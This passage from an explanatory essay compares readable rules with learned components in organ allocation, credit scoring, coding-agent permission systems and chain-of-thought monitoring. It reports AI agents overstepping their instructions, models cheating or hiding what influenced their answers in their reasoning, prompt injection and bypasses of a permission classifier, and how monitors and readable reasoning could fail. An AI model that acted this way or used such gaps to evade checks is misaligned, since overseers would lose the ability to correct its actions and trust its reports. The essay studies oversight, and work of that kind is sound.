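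There are good reasons to doubt that the full gain would appear in practice. The simulator uses doctors' past behaviour to predict which organs they will accept, and they might behave differently under a new ranking. OPOM was also compared with the version of MELD the network then used, which gave patients with liver cancer standard extra points that many specialists thought too generous. OPOM estimated those patients' risk directly. Some of the 418 probably came from correcting the extra points, which the network reduced in 2019 with an ordinary change to the written rules.

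OPOM is also a poor example of an opaque model, because it uses decision trees, which sort patients through a series of yes-or-no questions. Someone who had the trees and enough time could follow a single patient's path to the end. It would be much harder to see how the whole list would change if, for example, the network revised one of the questions.

The network did not adopt OPOM. In July 2023 it moved to MELD 3.0, a longer formula with six inputs, including sodium, albumin and the patient's sex. Women had been less likely than men to get a transplant, partly because they tend to have lower creatinine than men with the same kidney function. The new formula gives them 1.33 extra points. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues (2021), MELD 3.0 led to 7,788 deaths on the waiting list, compared with 7,850 under its predecessor. The OPOM and MELD 3.0 simulations started from different rules and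 years, so their gains are not directly comparable, but MELD 3.0's is clearly much smaller.

Readability helped with the correction, since specialists could point to the term that disadvantaged women and argue over how many points would make up for it. It is uncertain how much readability had to do with keeping MELD, because habit and doubts about the simulation could also explain it. If OPOM did save 418 people a year, premise 4 (that the need outweighs the lost performance) would be very hard to defend, since few patients would accept a higher risk of death so that they could calculate their own score.

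Since 2018, Britain has used a more complicated rule, offering many livers according to a *transplant benefit score*. The score combines 28 facts about the patient and the donor to estimate how much longer the patient would live with the transplant than without it. It counts only the next five years, so it leaves out most of the benefit to a 30-year-old who might gain four decades, as Arvind Narayanan and colleagues pointed out in a 2024 essay on whether the algorithm excludes younger patients. Outsiders could identify the problem because the method was public, but publishing a rule with 28 inputs does not make criticism likely, and the problem took several years to attract wide attention.

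### Whether readable rules cost accuracy

All this assumes premise 1, that the readable rule performs worse. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes that premise in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that on structured data with meaningful columns, such as age, income and number of arrests, readable models often do about as well as opaque ones. In that case nobody needs to estimate an opaque model's reasons, and Rudin thinks people should not try. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases.

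One of Rudin's examples is a rule, found by an algorithm rather than a person, that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. The rule predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial score whose questionnaire covers more than 130 items.

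Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect such results. When data are limited and outcomes partly random, many different models fit almost equally well, and if there are enough of them, some are likely to be simple. This does not guarantee that a simple model will fit a particular dataset well, and finding one can take a lot of computation.

Medical studies mostly support Rudin. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues predicted deaths among about 14,000 pneumonia patients. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Logistic regression, the traditional simple method, scored 0.843, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.846. The best score, 0.857, came from a learned model that adds up one curve per factor and a few charts for pairs of factors, all of which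 a doctor can inspect.

In the data, patients with asthma were less likely to die from pneumonia, because hospitals gave them more intensive care. A system that sent them home as low-risk could have killed some of them, yet a test on the same kind of data would have counted its predictions as correct. In the readable model, a doctor could find the asthma term and remove it. Here readability matters for performance, since the test did not measure what the hospital wanted.

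A 2019 review by Christodoulou and colleagues covered 71 studies that compared logistic regression with machine learning for clinical predictions. The two methods performed equally well on average in the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, while machine learning performed better in the 137 with a high risk. This suggests that careless testing produced many of machine learning's apparent gains.

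The evidence on credit is thinner but supports the same conclusion. In 2018 the scoring company FICO released data on about 10,000 applicants for home-equity credit and invited researchers to explain an opaque model. Rudin's team instead submitted a readable model and found it about as accurate. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on a broader set of problems, using 20 tabular datasets, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

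Newer methods may again outperform readable models. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Hollmann and colleagues described TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on millions of artificial tables. On real tables of up to 10,000 rows, it took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest earlier methods that had been tuned for four hours. If readable models only matched those earlier methods, they may now be behind. Rudin's claim also did not cover raw data. A learned model that reads every transaction in a bank account or every pixel of a scan can use information that would not fit on a scorecard.

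Even a small gap in accuracy can be worth money. Suppose a lender makes $2 billion of loans a year, 3.0% of them by value go bad, and it loses 60% of the value of those. If a learned model cut the rate to 2.9% without reducing lending, it would save the lender $1.2 million a year, though most researchers would call the two models equally accurate. That saving is the *g* in the condition for keeping a part.

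The lender could also look for a learned rule that is better than its old scorecard and still readable. Such a rule would satisfy every duty that the scorecard does, so the lender would have no legal reason to keep the hand-chosen weights. Where readable models perform as well as less readable ones, lenders can keep the short list of factors and points but let training determine what goes on it.

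## Permission systems

A permission system determines beforehand which actions a user, program or agent may carry out, while logs and reasons help people challenge an action after it has happened. This can involve both authority (whether someone entitled to allow the action has allowed it) and judgement (whether the action is wise).

Having the authority to act often doesn't coincide with judging well. An accountant who pays a genuine invoice without the approval the firm requires may have judged well but lacks the authority. An owner is authorized to make payments but shows bad judgment in paying a fraudster.

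Training can improve a learned component's judgement, but it can't settle who is entitled to decide, because that depends on what particular people have agreed to or granted. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) points out that the same action by an agent can be acceptable or forbidden depending on authorisation. It tests guardrails, programs that check an agent's actions, by changing only the evidence of permission for an operation. A guardrail that assesses only how dangerous an action is must fail this test, since it will give the same result whether or not the action is authorised.

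### Access lists, least privilege and default denial

Engineers worked out how to specify authority long before they had AI agents. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, describe an airline whose reservation agents may make and cancel bookings. Boarding agents may also print the passenger list for their own flights. The airline might withhold the list from reservation agents so that the right level of management considers any police request for it. A reservation agent might handle the request well, but the airline hasn't given them the authority to decide.

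An *access control list* names those who may use each file or service. Saltzer and Schroeder call anyone or anything that can receive such permissions a principal, which they define as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". The list therefore helps to show who should answer for an action as well as who may take it.

The principle of *least privilege* is that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. An agent that summarises invoices needs to read them but not pay them. With only read access, if it misunderstands an instruction, the company may get a bad summary but won't lose any money, even if nobody predicted the misunderstanding.

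*Default denial* means that nobody has access unless something grants it. This makes mistakes in setting permissions more likely to be noticed. Suppose an administrator sets permissions for 5,000 files and forgets 20. Under default denial, nobody can open those 20, and someone soon complains. If the default is to allow access, everyone can open them, and probably nobody complains.

Saltzer and Schroeder also want the mechanism to be small and simple. Ordinary use doesn't reveal a hole in a permission system, because ordinary users don't try to get in where they shouldn't. Someone therefore has to inspect the code line by line. People can do this with an access list and the short program that enforces it, but not with a neural network. Coding agents have had the most trouble with another of their principles, that protection should be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly.

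### One request through three checks

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, now combines fixed rules, prompts to the user and a learned classifier that sorts actions into "allow" and "block". Suppose a developer asks it to clean up a pull request (a set of changes proposed for merging into a shared codebase), and the agent decides to force-push, which overwrites the branch's history on the server.

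The harness checks the fixed rules first. A user or an administrator can write rules that deny an action, require approval for it, or allow it. According to Anthropic, the harness checks them in that order and applies the first match. Ordinary code enforces the rules, so nothing the model writes can change them. A company rule denying force pushes would end the request here, but in this case no rule matches. The harness also approves some actions automatically, such as reading files and making most edits inside the project, but a force push isn't one of them.

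The request then goes to the classifier, a second language model. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists force pushes among the actions it blocks by default. The developer can lift the block by naming both the action and the branch. If the developer says only "Clean up the pull request", they have named neither, so the classifier blocks the push and gives the agent a reason.

The agent now looks for another way, perhaps by adding an ordinary change on top of the old history. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the harness pauses automatic approval and prompts the developer to approve or reject the next action.

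Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own commentary, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. The classifier doesn't see the results of tool calls either, because they can contain planted instructions (prompt injections).

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked the user for permission before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. This is a very strict form of default denial, in which the person with authority decides every case.

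Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless, because most of the requests were probably harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they were willing to object when they had something meaningful to read.

A prompt often shows a command but not what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions went through without a prompt, often because the user was tired of answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for the user to make an informed decision.

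Users also wrote rules to stop the prompts, and many gave their agents almost full access through a system designed around least privilege. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a general-purpose programming language such as Python, which is nearly the same in practice. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

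Asking for permission more often can make an agent less safe, because it tires the user who reviews the requests. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, a few of them dangerous. If the harness asks about all 200, the exhausted user catches 10% of the dangerous ones. If it asks only about the ten that look riskiest, those ten include 70% of the dangerous actions, and the more alert user catches 60% of them. The second approach stops 42% of the dangerous actions with a twentieth of the prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches the same general conclusion using a model of a reviewer who tires, though it didn't observe real people.

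### The August 2026 change to a classifier

Anthropic first offered the classifier as an option called auto mode. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan, except in organisations with settings for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, where sessions still start with manual prompts.

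The main evidence for the change is a study of 1,053 professional testers whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor. They worked on code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

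Testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that people had approved, while people stopped only six that it allowed. These figures determine the rest of the table:

| Number of planted commands | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
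| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. Testers caught 5% of what the classifier missed, so their mistakes overlapped more than one might hope.

The share of dangerous commands that people stopped also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

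In real sessions the gap was smaller but in the same direction. Anthropic took sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade them for harm. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

The change also saves time. Business users who adopted auto mode shipped about 25% more pull requests. Claude also works nine times as long between interruptions as under the previous default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026). Early adopters may already be more productive, so the classifier may account for only part of the 25% increase, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful software.

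### How good the evidence is

Anthropic paid for the study and sells the product. More importantly, the testers had no stake in the code. A developer who could lose a week of their own work might read more carefully, at least for the first few prompts. The decline over a session is plausible, but the testers who saw 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers published in November, still lists less careful review as requests accumulate as a hypothesis for others to test.

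The headline comparison also leaves out false alarms. A classifier that blocked every action would have caught all 1,053 commands. An earlier test suggests that this one blocks far less than that, since it stopped 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees.

The study compared the classifier with review by tired humans, not with well-made fixed rules. Fatigue doesn't affect a fixed rule, such as a ban on deleting anything outside the project. If the planted commands were as clearly dangerous as Anthropic describes, a competent administrator might have stopped many of them with rules written in advance. The study is good evidence that learned judgement works better than people approving commands out of habit, but it provides little evidence about how it compares with a good access list.

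Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to that comparison in *Shall We Approve?*. They gave a coding agent 682 tasks in which an obvious way to do the work would cause harm, and tried several ways of approving its commands.

| Method of approval | Tasks ending in harm | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 57.4% |
| CARE, a rule-based checker | 15.0% | 47.9% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% |
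| Caper, the researchers' own system | 6.7% | 48.6% |

The rule-based checker and auto mode differed by one task. The result doesn't cleanly compare rules with learning, because CARE sends a language model the cases its rules can't resolve. Wu and colleagues also ran auto mode with another company's model as the classifier, so the result may not reflect how well auto mode works with Anthropic's own model.

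They attribute the weak results to both systems mainly reading the text of a command, which may not reveal what the command does. A standard command to clear out old build files can delete only those files in one project and the source code in another, depending on the project's setup. Caper runs each command in a sealed copy of the project, records which files changed and which connections the command attempted, and gives a language model a short report. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state. The recording and restoring are hand-built, and only the verdict is learned. Caper did best in the comparison because its hand-built parts gave the model better evidence to judge.

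People can do much better than 13.6% when prompts are few and readable. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people with no software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of these seven. When a model handled routine actions and referred the rest to the user, including all seven of these, people blocked 53.9%.

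People who first wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data did worst, at about 40%. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, although they could have decided in advance what to allow. This suggests that ordinary users don't set permissions well, but it isn't evidence about administrators who write rules for a living.

However, approving the lounge pass may not have been a mistake. Someone spending their own money is entitled to change their mind, and their approval gives the agent permission. The testers in Anthropic's study, who were shown commands that nobody should run, made errors of judgement, but Yan's participants may sometimes have just exercised their authority in a way the study's design didn't allow for.

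Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of AI tools, accepts that the classifier is better than constantly clicking to approve actions, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands got through and wants more independent confirmation. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent test of auto mode, used deliberately ambiguous requests and found that the classifier missed far more than Anthropic had reported. It missed especially many when the agent acted by editing files, which the classifier often doesn't check.

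Anthropic also commissioned a test in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models with the permission checks off, so the models themselves accounted for nearly all of the resistance. Crosley (2026) writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that a security researcher reported, less than three weeks after the announcement, that most of a handful of attempts to get past auto mode had succeeded, using an approach the 720 didn't include.

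### What stayed fixed

Anthropic kept fixed rules in its permission system and added the classifier after them as what it calls a "second gate". An administrator's deny rule blocks an action before it reaches the classifier, and neither the user nor the classifier can override the rule.

The classifier's instructions also prohibit some categories of action. For example, it should never approve sending a company's code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. These prohibitions are weaker than deny rules because they are written in prose that the classifier has to interpret. If it doesn't recognise that an upload contains a secret, it can't apply the prohibition.

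Limits that a user states in conversation are even weaker. If a developer writes "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block pushes. It finds the instruction by rereading the conversation before each decision, so the limit can disappear when the harness summarises old messages to save space. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a guarantee to write a deny rule.

Deny rules also have gaps, because they typically match the text of a command, and a programmer can often write the same action another way. The firmest limits are on what the agent can reach. Anthropic's Managed Agents, for example, keeps credentials away from Claude's code and stores many of them in a vault that only a separate program can open. If the vault has no credential for the payroll system, the agent can't log in to it by rewording a command. Willison prefers this approach, which is essentially least privilege,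 to relying on a classifier to recognise every dangerous action.

The customers that Anthropic presents as successes use the classifier alongside fixed rules and manual review. At Nuro, a self-driving company, engineers block the most dangerous commands, and the classifier works within those limits. One engineer there switches back to manual review before posting comments on colleagues' code. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks every call by hand when working on live infrastructure, and told Vorwerck, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens."

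Claude Code broadly moved routine judgement to a learned classifier and left authority in specified rules, but the rules don't always prevail. When auto mode starts, the harness suspends users' broadest allow rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let commands skip the classifier. The classifier's judgement then overrides a permission that someone with authority wrote, although this can only make the system stricter, and the user can restore the rule by switching modes.

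The classifier also has to decide whether the user has authorised an action. It seems to be worse at this than at recognising danger. When Anthropic tested an early version on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as authorisation. The engineers tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix they found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

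This evidence supports the argument for specified authority better than the study of testers does, but the sample is small. About nine misses in 52 are compatible with a true miss rate of 9% to 30%, and newer models may read consent more accurately. Even a model that read consent perfectly could not supply an authorisation that nobody gave.

Permission rules usually have little effect on an agent's performance, because most of them forbid things the agent rarely needs to do. They make performance worse when the forbidden action is the right one. For example, if an agent could end a website outage at 3 a.m. by restoring a database, a rule that requires an administrator's approval might keep the site down until someone wakes up. A company that keeps the rule anyway accepts worse performance so that it can decide who controls the database.

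### Signed payment mandates

A company can set rules for what its own agent may do, but those rules don't help a shop that receives an order from a stranger's agent and wants to know whether the stranger agreed to pay. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, addresses this with *mandates*, which are digitally signed statements of what a customer has authorised.

To sign a mandate, the customer's device uses a secret key to compute a signature from the exact text. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone later changes the price from $300 to $3,000. Google's second version, released in April 2026, also lets agents pay when the customer isn't present, following instructions the customer approved in advance.

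Suppose a customer signs a mandate for flights and a hotel costing at most $3,000. The payment fails if the agent picks a $3,200 trip that the customer would probably have loved, but goes through if it picks a dismal one for $2,900. The mandate proves that the customer authorised the spending, but it can't make the agent choose well. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) points out that someone who approves a holiday budget of this kind hasn't approved every choice the agent makes within it.

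A signed mandate is a better case for a hand-built structure than Claude Code's rules are. A shop in a dispute with a customer needs proof of what that customer agreed to, and a learned model's prediction isn't proof, even if the model predicts what customers want with 99% accuracy. The signature shows only that someone used the customer's key, not that the customer understood the terms or that nobody had stolen the key. And if the mandate is for "a nice hotel near the beach", someone still has to interpret it.

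So far, few businesses seem to use such mandates. In April, Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in securely. Mastercard contributed a related system, and the FIDO Alliance said a working group would review and develop both. Counts of AP2's users are hard to find, but Rijo's *Explaining UCP* (2026) reported in September that only 26 sites had adopted Google's companion shopping protocol. In October, PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) noted that shops, banks and card networks don't routinely exchange information about what a customer authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, which manages technical standards for card payments, is developing its own framework for exchanging this information. With so many competing standards, PYMNTS expects no single winner (*The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards*, 2026).

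Customers are already shopping through AI agents before the standards are finished. According to Meta figures cited in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026), about 10 million Americans downloaded the company's Muse agent in 40 days, shopping was its most common use, and purchases averaged more than $200. Shops are evidently willing to take these orders while the proof of authority is still being developed. They may become less willing once customers start disputing what their agents bought.

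## Reasoning written in human language

A permission system can stop an agent's action but reveals little about why the agent attempted it. Developers often look for the reason in the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026), the policy analyst Peter Wildeford points out that this text was one of the few things that let outsiders reconstruct the Hugging Face break-in.

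Readable reasoning is only partly hand-built. People decided to have models reason through text, and they keep that reasoning readable largely by choosing not to build alternatives. But nobody specified which words a model should use or what they should mean. Models reason in human language because they learned from human text, which *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) attributes to luck.

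No partner's software depends on the reasoning being written in human language, and hardly any law requires it, so *c* and *l* are both close to zero in the condition for when an owner keeps a part. The remaining reasons to keep it are *a*, the value the owner puts on being answerable, and the developer's own use of the text to find faults.

### Why hard problems pass through text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. A layer can do many calculations in parallel, but a step that depends on another step's result has to wait for a later layer. Information only moves up the stack, and it gets back to the bottom when the model writes a token and then reads it. Any long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore go through the written text at some point, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

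The text limits how much information the model can pass from one step to the next, because a token can carry far less than the internal state behind it. Higher layers can still use the internal states behind earlier words, but the first layer receives only the words.

*Recurrent depth*, also called a looped transformer, loosens this limit. The model runs its internal state through the same block of layers several times before producing each token. In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues built an experimental version with two opening layers, a repeatable block of four, and two closing layers. With *r* passes through the block, the calculation uses 2 + 4*r* + 2 layers, or 8 for one pass and 132 for 32. If each layer performs one step, a problem with 13,200 dependent steps needs at least 1,650 tokens with one pass and 100 with 32. Models usually write more than the minimum, but looping reduces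 how much they need to write.

The main reason to give up readable reasoning is to save computing power. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less of it. Hiding part of the reasoning also makes it harder for rivals to train their own models on it. So the gain from giving up readable reasoning, *g*, may be large, whereas for audit logs it was close to zero. Latent communication between models offers similar savings, with a similar loss of readability.

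### What researchers asked for in 2025

In their July 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity for safety. The paper's 41 authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body.

They gave two reasons why a monitor, usually another AI model, can learn something from a model's written reasoning. On hard tasks, a model has to write its reasoning down. On easier ones, it often does so anyway, and models have sometimes written that they were about to cheat on a task. The first reason is stronger, but it helps only if the most harmful acts require long reasoning, which they think is likely for many severe risks but not certain.

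Several changes could make a model's written reasoning less useful. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep the language clear. Rewarding the reasoning for looking good could make it a poorer guide to how the model reached its answer. A new architecture might let a model reason without writing.

The paper recommended that developers measure monitorability, publish the results in the documents that accompany a new model, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. A developer might, for example, go back to an earlier version of a model or reconsider a new architecture. But the paper said a developer might be right to supervise the reasoning if this made a model behave much better and reduced monitorability only slightly.

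Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI has tried not to supervise its models' reasoning during training. The company hid the raw reasoning text from users of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, mainly to protect the text from pressure to look presentable and secondarily to prevent imitation. This protects the reasoning as evidence but lets the company decide who sees it.

### How to measure monitorability

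UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Reasoning text is one kind of evidence.

OpenAI's main measure comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*. A monitor answers a question about what a model did, such as whether it cheated, and researchers compare the answer with the truth. The score is the share of true cases the monitor detects multiplied by the share of false cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest runs scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run catches all the cheating but scores zero because it clears none of the honest runs.

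OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) concluded that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. In March 2026, OpenAI found that its models' reasoning was still generally easy to monitor.

### Recurrent depth and Astra

In early September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in part of its next model, GPT-6 Astra. Kahn reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, wrote, "I want to prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting" (quoted in Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate*, 2026). He presumably feared that rivals would think OpenAI had abandoned readable reasoning and do the same.

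Several critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that other companies might take the technique further even if OpenAI did not.

How much Astra loops is still unclear. Pachocki promised to give details of the architecture later, and as late as 5 December, draganover (2026) wrote in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* only that Astra was "reportedly" a looped transformer. The drop in monitorability is much better established, because OpenAI announced it when it released the model on 3 September.

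OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and includes results from AISI. One AISI test measures how difficult a competition maths problem a model can solve without writing any reasoning. The result is the difficulty, in minutes of work, at which the model succeeds half the time. Other tests ask the model to follow an instruction about its reasoning text, such as using only lowercase letters. A high score on these tests is a warning sign because text that a model can control is less trustworthy as evidence.

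| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Maths without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Instructions about the reasoning followed (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Instructions about the reasoning followed, in texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |

The maths result may be too high because AISI could not rule out that Astra had been trained on some of the problems. AISI could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, although it was more compressed and contained more phrases with no clear meaning.

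On OpenAI's main measure, a monitor given only the reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of text. Much of the difference arose because Astra wrote less, and in most tests the difference shrank or disappeared when the texts were equally long. A monitor given only the actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but one given both actions and reasoning generally did worse.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because other tests showed that it respected safety and security restrictions better than Sol. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on the system card, objects that some of the evidence for this improvement came from reading Astra's reasoning, which had just become less informative. The objection doesn't apply to tests based only on what the model did.

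The card also states that OpenAI "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned. The card does not define the limit, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* points out.

### Why the reasoning became less informative

OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning text, and fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on that text in training. Korbak, who had moved to OpenAI, attributed the drop in monitorability to the model's greater intelligence. According to Sify, the researcher Sebastian Raschka also cautioned against blaming the looping, because no one had publicly confirmed a connection.

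*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* accepts that capability explains much of the decline but argues that something else must also have changed. It estimates that a model with Astra's general ability would score five to nine minutes on the maths test, but Astra scored 31. Control over the reasoning also rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI had reported in March that such training reduced it. The argument is reasonable, but the estimate depends on a trend through few models, and the 31-minute result may be inflated.

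OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on 10 November 2026, examined two indirect signs of poor monitorability: how well a model reasons without writing and how well it can control what it writes. Some architectural changes improved reasoning without writing, and so did lower *perplexity*, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control. OpenAI calls the two signs imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

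The finding about perplexity is the most awkward for anyone who wants to preserve readable reasoning. Lowering perplexity is the basic aim of a language model's initial training, so a developer can reject recurrent depth, never reward or punish the reasoning text, and still get a model that needs to write less. Readable reasoning can therefore lose its value without anyone deciding to remove it, whereas an access list stays the same until someone edits it.

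AISI reached a similar conclusion on 2 December from its own tests of models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected in May. Its May report, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), had drawn on 25 expert interviews to predict how oversight might erode. OpenAI and AISI both had access to unreleased models, and AISI has no product to defend, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence that monitorability is weakening, but weaker evidence of how fast.

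### Whether the text was ever a faithful record

Some researchers think reasoning written in human language was less informative than all this suggests. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions. When the hints changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 only 39%. In one of OpenAI's tests of Astra on health questions, the reasoning similarly gave a plausible independent case for an answer that an outside influence had shifted.

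Kaya Stechly, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues trained small transformers to solve mazes by first writing out the steps of a search. When they replaced the steps in the training data with steps from unrelated mazes, the models solved new mazes about as well, and sometimes better. Apparently the intermediate text could help even when it didn't describe a real search of the maze. But these were small models trained only on mazes, and they had never learned to use human language.

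In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) accused OpenAI of being about to cross a safety "redline", but accepted, citing Kambhampati, that monitoring reasoning written in human language is imperfect.

The usual reply is that a monitor doesn't need a complete record of the model's reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats monitorability as a more concrete goal than faithfulness. It measures legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

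Incomplete text can still be useful, mostly for detecting misbehaviour rather than ruling it out. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of its runs, and its reasoning looks suspicious in 60% of those runs and in 1% of the others. A suspicious text then raises the probability of misbehaviour from 1% to about 38%, which would justify an investigation. A clean text lowers it only from 1% to 0.4%. Monitoring can therefore catch a good deal of misbehaviour without coming close to proving that a model is safe. Korbak and colleagues warned against this false sense of security.

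Other checks might eventually replace reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI says it is committed to monitorability in general, which might come from reading a model's internal activity or from training it to confess to misbehaviour. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests that developers may need to train a second model to translate internal reasoning into readable text. Monitoring a model's actions already works well for many destructive acts, but it often can't distinguish an honest mistake from a deliberate one. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* reports no promising backup yet, and Pachocki expects AI progress to be limited increasingly by how far people can trust their monitoring.

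### Training models to be readable

If readability can disappear as a side effect of training, developers might be able to train it back in. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, summarise their October paper with Christos Louizos and David Krueger, which adds a training stage for this purpose. This stage rewards reasoning that is informative about the model's own output.

The reward is based on *mutual information*, the amount by which reading one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

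*I*(*C*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*)

Here *C* is the reasoning, *Y* is the output, and *H* is uncertainty in bits. If a model is equally likely to approve or refuse a request, a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty. Reasoning that always makes the decision clear removes that bit, but stock phrases that appear before either decision don't reduce the uncertainty.

The researchers tested the method on three models whose reasoning had been deliberately made less monitorable, in one case by training it to be shorter. Monitorability improved in all three. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

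The method uses no monitor, so it avoids the usual objection to training on reasoning text, which is that a model can earn the reward just by writing reasoning that passes a monitor. But the method still puts pressure on the reasoning, which OpenAI's rule was meant to avoid. A text can also predict an output accurately without describing what caused it. And recovering readability in test models doesn't show that the method would work on a model like Astra, which can solve many problems with hardly any text.

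If training models to reason readably did work, readability would no longer depend on luck. It would also become a learned component, trained to meet a need other than performance, and people would have to keep choosing to spend effort on that training.

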